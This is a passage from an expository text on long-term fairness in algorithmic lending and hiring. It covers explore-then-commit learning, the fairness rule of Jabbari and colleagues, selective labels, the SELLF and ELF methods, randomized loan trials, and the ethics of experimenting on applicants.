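The reported rewards likely include a constant of 10 that the bank receives whatever it does. If so, the policies earned 0.43, 0.41, 0.40 and 0 from lending, and the last one reached a gap of zero by refusing everyone. Planning for feedback then cost the bank about 7% of its lending profit compared with the race-blind policy, not the 0.3% calculated from the raw figures. If the 10 is instead ordinary profit, the last policy is only 4% less profitable than the race-blind one, and a regulator might well prefer it. The four policies rank the same under both interpretations.

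### Hiring one applicant at a time

Parity can be measured at every step only if each step includes members of both groups. When an employer considers one applicant at a time and that applicant is a woman, its hiring rate for women at that step is either 0% or 100%, and its rate for men is undefined. Group fairness can then be calculated only over a history of decisions (Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues, 2023, *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*).

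Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, apply this idea to a simulated employer that is building a team. Applicants come from a simulator of the Belgian population, and the employer sees each applicant and the current team before deciding whether to hire. A score from −1 to 1 estimates how much the applicant would improve the company, and the employer should hire if the score is 0.5 or higher. The model keeps a history of applicants, decisions, rewards and feedback, and calculates the difference in treatment between men and women over a sliding window of the most recent decisions. It records group membership with a date, so someone who grows older before applying again can count in a different age group, which the linear program for cumulative rewards does not allow.

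The window keeps the calculation manageable. Cimpean and colleagues also measure individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, by comparing applicants in pairs. Ten thousand applicants form about 50 million pairs.

The length of the window also affects whether treatment counts as equal. For the bank that approved 20% and then 80% of applicants, approval rates are equal within each year but differ by 24 points over the two years together. A short window also drops past decisions sooner. If an employer rejects every woman among 100 applicants and then treats men and women alike, a window of 100 decisions will no longer include those rejections after the next 100 applicants, although none of the rejected women has received anything. A longer window counts past decisions for longer, but it may force the employer to correct imbalances that arose under conditions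 that no longer hold.

Short windows also make hiring rates erratic. If a window contains ten women, one decision moves their hiring rate by ten percentage points. An employer that has just rejected several women can gain more from hiring the next one than her qualifications justify. Two equally qualified women who apply a week apart may therefore get different answers, which is unfair to them as individuals even if the policy is fair between groups.

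In their experiments, Cimpean and colleagues found that neither kind of fairness necessarily implies the other. Their method learned fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. It produces a range of trade-offs, so an employer and its stakeholders can see what they would lose under each before choosing one.

Equality of opportunity was easier to apply in the simulator than it would be at a company, because it requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified. The simulator calculates the correct decision for each applicant from the score. A company learns how good an applicant was only if it hires her, and only after she has worked there for some time.

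## Learning how decisions change people

An employer that rejects an applicant doesn't find out how well she would have worked or how the job would have changed her prospects. The policies in the earlier sections depend on this kind of knowledge, in the form of transition probabilities that describe how a loan, a job or a refusal changes people. Researchers mostly set these probabilities by hand in their simulations. A real institution has to estimate them from its own records, and its past decisions determine which outcomes those records include.

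This can leave a bank stuck with a wrong estimate. In the earlier two-score example, a far-sighted bank that loses 0.2 on a loan to a low scorer in group B still lends to everyone, because the loan raises her score half the time. Lending to B is profitable for such a bank whenever the probability of a rise is above 0.2. A bank that wrongly estimates it at 0.1 refuses all of B and earns 0.50 per period instead of 0.60. Because it makes no loans to B, it never sees the score increases that would correct its estimate.

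Smaller errors do less damage. Suppose the loss is 0.8, the tolerance is 0.1, and the bank believes that a loan raises a low score 50% of the time when the true figure is 30%. It lends to low scorers with probability 6/7, as before. The gap between the groups is 0.114 instead of 0.10, and the bank earns 0.33 instead of the 0.41 it expected.

### Exploring first and optimising afterwards

Wen and colleagues consider unknown transitions in *Fairness with Dynamics* (2019), an early version of the paper that introduced the loan model. Their method, explore-then-commit, has three steps:

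1. For the first N₀ applicants, the bank uses a starting policy that ignores the applicant's state, such as tossing a coin for every loan.
2. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and takes these shares as its estimates of the transition probabilities.
3. It finds the best fair policy as if the estimates were exact, and uses that policy for everyone else.

If the individual reward depends only on the action, the starting policy satisfies demographic parity whatever the transitions are, because it ignores the state.

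The bank follows each applicant for T periods. Wen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy keeps the gap within the tolerance ε and earns within ε of the best policy that meets a stricter tolerance of ε/4, if

N₀ = 128 × T² × S² × R² × log(2S²A/δ) / (λ²ε²)

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and λ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair under the starting policy. With 10 states, 2 actions, 50 periods, rewards up to 1, λ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05, the logarithm is about 9 and N₀ is about 1.15 × 10¹³, more than a thousand times the world's population.

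These inputs are also optimistic. Ten states and two actions make 20 combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the lowest frequency can be at most 0.05. To reach that, the bank would have to choose between the two actions with equal probability for every applicant, and applicants would have to spend equal time in all ten states.

The number is so large because the proof covers the worst case, which requires every estimated probability to be within 0.000025 of the truth. With about 10,000 observations of each combination, a bank could get within 0.01, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the gap is below 40, when the gap can never exceed 1. An intermediate step in the same proof already gives the result with about 300 billion applicants, and counting all 50 periods of each applicant's data would cut that to roughly 6 billion. A real bank might need far fewer, but the theorem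 doesn't show how many.

The method's regret is the total reward that the bank gives up compared with the best policy under the stricter tolerance. The bank loses a roughly fixed amount of reward on each of the N₀ applicants it uses to explore, so this loss is proportional to N₀ and therefore to 1/ε². If there are N applicants in total, the bank loses at most ε on each later one, or at most Nε altogether. Setting ε = N^(−1/3) makes both parts proportional to N^(2/3), the rate that Wen and colleagues state. They print the tolerance as N^(−2/3), which must be a mistake, because N₀ would then be proportional to N^(4/3), more than the total number of applicants. Because ε is also the fairness tolerance, the rate holds only if the tolerance tightens as the number of applicants grows.

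A more practical problem is the starting policy, which Wen and colleagues define as the most profitable policy that ignores the state. In the loan model, that policy would lend to nobody, because an average first loan to someone without a loan history loses the bank about a fifth of the money lent. The bank would then learn nothing about loans, and λ would be zero. To use the method, it has to make many loans at random and accept the losses.

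Exploration also changes the people the bank is trying to learn about. When the bank doesn't know the starting distribution of applicants, Wen and colleagues propose using the starting policy until the population settles, then optimising from there. Their guarantee of a near-optimal result applies only to the population at that point. If refusals harm people, a long period of random refusals could leave that population worse off than it was at the start. Wen and colleagues call these approaches naïve and leave better ones to future work.

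### When the learner may not favour a worse option

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, impose a different kind of fairness on the learning process. In any state, the institution may not choose one action more often than another unless the first is worth more to the institution in the long run. For example, an employer deciding which university to recruit from must pick at random until it is confident that one university's graduates are the better choice.

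The best policy already satisfies this rule, so the rule reduces the institution's reward only while the institution is still learning the transitions. That loss can be enormous. Suppose an employer recruits each year from either a familiar university or an unfamiliar one. Recruiting from the unfamiliar one for ten years in a row might build a stronger pool of applicants, but a single year back at the familiar one would undo the progress. The employer can't tell whether the effort is worthwhile until the tenth year.

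An employer that is free to favour the unfamiliar university learns the answer in ten years. Under the fairness rule, it must toss a coin every year until it knows, and the ten heads in a row it needs take 2,046 years on average. Jabbari and colleagues prove that, in general, the learning time can grow as kⁿ, where k is the number of actions and n the number of states.

Jabbari and colleagues also try two weaker rules. The first lets the institution choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, and learning still takes exponential time. The second only forbids favouring a substantially worse action, and it shortens learning much more. Their algorithm for the second rule acts at random in states it has little data on, and elsewhere chooses only among actions that are close to the best. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but includes a factor of k^(1/(1−γ)),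 where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. They prove that some exponential dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

| Discount factor | Factor with two actions |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 1,000 |
| 0.95 | about 1 million |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁰ |

Patient institutions lost the least by treating groups equally in the earlier sections, but here they learn the most slowly because the value of their actions depends on events further in the future.

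The university example is a worst case, since most employers get some evidence along the way. The rule is also a weak standard of fairness. An employer may favour group A whenever A is the better choice and choose at random whenever B is, which Jabbari and colleagues call "conditional discrimination". Because the rule ranks actions by their value to the institution, it also permits any profitable refusal.

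### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Lenders see repayment only among people who got loans, a problem called selective labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this problem can make a fairness test useless. Suppose a bank aims for equality of opportunity, meaning equal approval rates among people who would repay, but approves 80 of 100 such people in one group and 20 of 100 in the other. If it calculates the rates using only the people it accepted, it gets 80 of 80 and 20 of 20. The measured gap is zero for every policy, because everyone in the calculation was accepted.

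A bank can instead use a model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. The predictions bring in errors of their own. Let r be the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e the average prediction error among the refused, that is, the predicted share who would repay minus the true share. For the gap between the groups' shares of people who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B)

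In this invented example, with 100 people in each group, the model is equally pessimistic about both groups, with an error of −0.1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60 | 30 |
| Refused, would repay | 20 | 5 |
| Refused, would repay according to the model | 14 | 2 |
| Accepted, repay | 30 | 45 |
| Would repay in total, true and measured | 50 and 44 | 50 and 47 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay, true and measured | 60% and 68% | 90% and 96% |

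The groups are equally likely to repay, but the measured shares differ by 3 points because the bank refuses one group more often, so the same error affects more of that group (0.6 × (−0.1) − 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03). The pessimistic estimates also make the bank's approval rates among people who would repay look higher than they are, and the overstatement is larger for the group it refuses more.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap in shares stays within the tolerance if the measured gap and the error term are each at most half the tolerance. Equality of opportunity needs a stricter version of the same conditions. The error is hard to estimate for people whose outcomes nobody saw. They estimate it from people whom earlier policies accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. If a type of applicant makes up 40% of the refused and 4% of the accepted, each accepted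 person of that type counts ten times.

The weighting works only if every type of person whom the bank may now refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. If a bank has always used the same strict threshold, it has no accepted applicants below it, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data. Most of the optimal policies in the earlier sections are threshold policies, so a bank that follows one of them stops collecting data on what happens when it accepts people below the threshold.

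Their algorithm, SELLF, therefore trains a lender with two penalties. The first applies when the measured gap exceeds half the tolerance. The second applies when the people the lender refuses differ too much from those it has accepted, which pushes it to accept some uncertain applicants. The table shows results from the simulated lending market with scores from 1 to 10, where every lender starts with 1,000 units of money and the tolerance is 0.05.

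| Lender | True gap in approval rates among those who would repay | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Method of Xu and colleagues, using accepted people only | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| Fairness-trained lender that sees everyone's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an acceptance probability below 25% | 0.05 | 1,326 |

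SELLF reduces profit by about 60%, from 625 to 246 above the starting sum. The last row shows that it can still meet the tolerance when some people have no chance of acceptance, so mild violations of the overlap condition may be tolerable. SELLF did less well in a simulation of admission to a preparatory course, where the aim was for equal shares of students to be able to pass an exam. It reduced the gap only to 0.12, from 0.15 with an algorithm trained for reward alone, because students' starting positions mattered more than the decisions.

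The simulated lender made 500,000 decisions during training, and its mistakes harmed no real people. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by trying out policies may be infeasible where decisions have serious consequences, and they suggest using historical data instead.

### Using records of past decisions

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, had already proposed a method of that kind, called ELF, which needs no model of how decisions change people. The bank supplies records of past applicants, the decision on each, and a later measurement of how each person fared, such as her savings rate after two years.

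The bank then has to estimate how people would have fared under a policy it has never used. ELF weights each person's outcome by the probability that the new policy would make the decision they received, divided by the probability that the old policy would. Suppose the old policy gave loans to 25 of 100 similar applicants, chosen at random. Those 25 later saved 8% of their income, and the 75 who were refused saved 4%. Under a new policy that lends to half of such applicants, each past loan counts 0.50/0.25 = 2 times and each refusal 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 times. The estimated average is (25 × 2 × 8% + 75 × 0.67 × 4%)/100 = 6%.

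ELF uses one part of the records to choose a policy and the other part to test whether a group's average outcome will be at least as good as a set level, such as the group's average under the old policy. If the evidence isn't strong enough, ELF returns "No Solution Found". Weber and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a policy that falls short of the set level is no higher than a threshold the user chooses, such as 5%. They also prove that, with enough data and under mild further conditions, ELF will find an acceptable policy if one exists.

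A limit of this kind sets a minimum outcome for each group, so a bank can't satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off. It also allows any gap between the groups, as long as both meet the minimum.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, using a classifier that predicts who will find a full-time job. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a policy that broke the limits for Black or white people. It needed about 4,000 records to return a policy in 91% of trials. Methods that enforce single-round criteria such as demographic parity returned policies that broke at least one of the limits.

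However, Weber and colleagues generated each person's later outcome artificially, as a weighted sum of the classifier's prediction and random noise. A positive prediction therefore helps everyone by the same amount, and over-lending cannot occur. In effect, a policy meets the limits if it gives each race at least as many positive predictions as the old policy did. The experiment confirms that the statistical guarantee works but provides no evidence about real delayed effects.

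ELF assumes that the world is the same when the bank uses the new policy as when it collected the data, which is a strong assumption if outcomes take years to appear. It also requires past decisions to have been partly random, at least wherever the new policy would decide differently. If the old policy gave a type of applicant no chance of a loan, the weight would require dividing by zero. If it gave such applicants a 1% chance, a single borrower could count 50 times.

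### Loans approved at random

For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African lender that deliberately introduced this kind of randomness. The lender made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%, with a median size of $127. In late 2004, its loan officers sorted rejected first-time applicants into hopeless and marginal cases. A computer then told the officers to approve 325 of the 787 marginal applicants, chosen at random. Officers followed the instruction for 53% of these applicants, while 2% of the other 462 got a loan.

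Six to twelve months later, a survey firm interviewed 80% of the households. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they got a loan, because the officers had chosen which of the selected applicants to approve. The selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the household. They were also 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, although that estimate is less certain. The effects on those who borrowed were probably about twice as large. Their mental health was somewhat worse on average, mainly because of stress, but J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that symptoms of depression fell among men.

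These results bear on the refusal penalty in the loan model. All the applicants had a job when they applied, and those the lender refused were less likely to keep it, which fits the assumption that going without credit does damage. The trial can't show whether the loans helped or the refusals hurt, because it measures only the difference in outcomes between applicants who were offered loans and those who were refused. That difference is enough to rank lending policies by their effect on a group, because how the group would fare if the bank refused everyone doesn't depend on the policy. It isn't enough to tell whether a policy leaves the group worse off than it was at the start.

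The lender also made about $32 on each of these loans, by a conservative estimate, which was less than on its usual ones. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of them. Interest came to 47% of the amount lent, so the lender would have broken even at a repayment probability of 0.68 if defaulters had paid back nothing. Some defaulters paid back part of the loan, so its break-even point was lower. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, a borrower's score rises on average only if the repayment probability is above two thirds, so a lender charging these rates could profit from loans that lower borrowers' scores on average.

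Karlan and Zinman found no sign that this happened. One and two years after the trial, the selected applicants were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, and among people who had one, the average was no different. That comparison of averages is less reliable because the loans changed who had a score. Under the assumed score changes, a 71.5% repayment rate would raise scores by about 11 points per borrower, or 5 or 6 points averaged across everyone selected, which is probably too little for a trial of this size to detect.

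Results from one market may not carry over to another. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman report a similar trial with small businesses in Manila and describe the effects as "diffuse, heterogeneous, and surprising". They found some evidence that profits rose, apparently because businesses shed unproductive workers. A loan that helps the borrower can therefore lead to someone else losing a job, which none of the models above includes.

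The South African trial is also small for finding a fair policy. Its 787 applicants were enough to estimate a few average effects, but the linear program needs the effect of a loan and of a refusal for every score in every group.

### Exploration in hiring

Employers face the same problem with applicants from groups they have rarely hired. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares a large American firm's human screeners with two algorithms for choosing who gets a first interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other ranks applicants by the highest chance that is plausible given the data. If two applicants both have a predicted chance of 20%, but the plausible range is 18% to 22% for one and 10% to 30% for the other, it picks the second.

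Both algorithms update their predictions as results come in. Only the optimistic one chooses people partly for what the firm will learn from them.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed | Share of those interviewed who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploration produces about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than prediction alone, but 17 more than the human screeners did. The exploring algorithm had no diversity target. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the firm's past data contained less information about people like them. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the screeners had.

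Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on past records rather than running them at the firm, so they also faced selective labels. They inferred the results of uninterviewed applicants from interviewed ones with similar CVs, which is reasonable if screeners saw little beyond the CV. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which supports this assumption. Li and colleagues measured quality by whether an applicant received and accepted a job offer, so any bias among the firm's interviewers carries over into the measure.

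The study covers who would get a job, but not how being hired or rejected changes people afterwards. In the 2020 working paper, Li and colleagues simulated shifts in applicants' hiring potential over time and found that algorithms that explore learned about these shifts more effectively. There too, the researchers chose the shifts themselves.

The exploring algorithm breaks the rule of Jabbari and colleagues, who note that optimism about uncertain options often does so. Their rule would have the firm toss a coin between two applicants with equal predictions. Here, that would protect applicants the firm already knows a lot about and slow its learning about the rest.

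### Experimenting on applicants

Jabbari and colleagues apply their rule during learning because, they argue, excusing unfairness in that period could let the institution badly mistreat the people it learns from, especially if the learning takes a long time or never ends. They also see no easy way to allow a few exceptions. An employer that may break the rule in 1% of its decisions can discriminate against a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

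Consent is another problem. The South African lender did not tell applicants that a computer had made part of the decision at random, and neither the survey firm nor the people it interviewed knew about the experiment.

Karlan and Zinman reply that the lender experimented only on people it had already rejected, so it turned down nobody who would normally have qualified. This answers the charge of unfair refusals well, but it is less convincing about the approvals. More than a quarter of the extra loans were not fully repaid, and the lender pursued defaulters with collection agents, court summonses and wage deductions. Borrowers did better on average, but that does not help someone who would have been better off without the loan. Any such borrower did apply for it, though, and the lender gives its ordinary borrowers the same terms and treatment.

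This defence doesn't apply to explore-then-commit. Its starting policy ignores the state, so it approves or refuses every applicant by coin toss, and half of the people who would certainly have got a loan don't get one. A bank can avoid this by making all its usual loans and randomising only among people it would otherwise refuse, but then it learns nothing about how refusal affects its good customers. That matters only if it intends to refuse some of them, as a bank does when it levels down.

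Refusing to experiment also harms people. The bank that wrongly believed loans rarely helped group B went on refusing the whole group, and no one in B could prove it wrong. The bank's ignorance harms people in that position indefinitely, whereas a trial spreads a smaller risk over a limited number of people for a limited time. The argument for a trial is strongest when the same applicants come back, because they benefit from what the bank has learned. It is weaker when the trial's borrowers take the risk and other people, who apply later, get the benefit.

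In hiring, an extra interview takes only an afternoon of a candidate's time, so trying out unfamiliar applicants at that stage does them little harm. But the number of interviews is limited, and each one used for exploration is one that another applicant doesn't get. Lenders can make extra loans without turning down other borrowers, but their trial borrowers risk debt they can't repay. A lender could reduce that risk by promising not to pursue trial borrowers who default. It would then have to tell them, and borrowers who know they won't be pursued may repay less often, which would distort the repayment rate the lender set out to measure.
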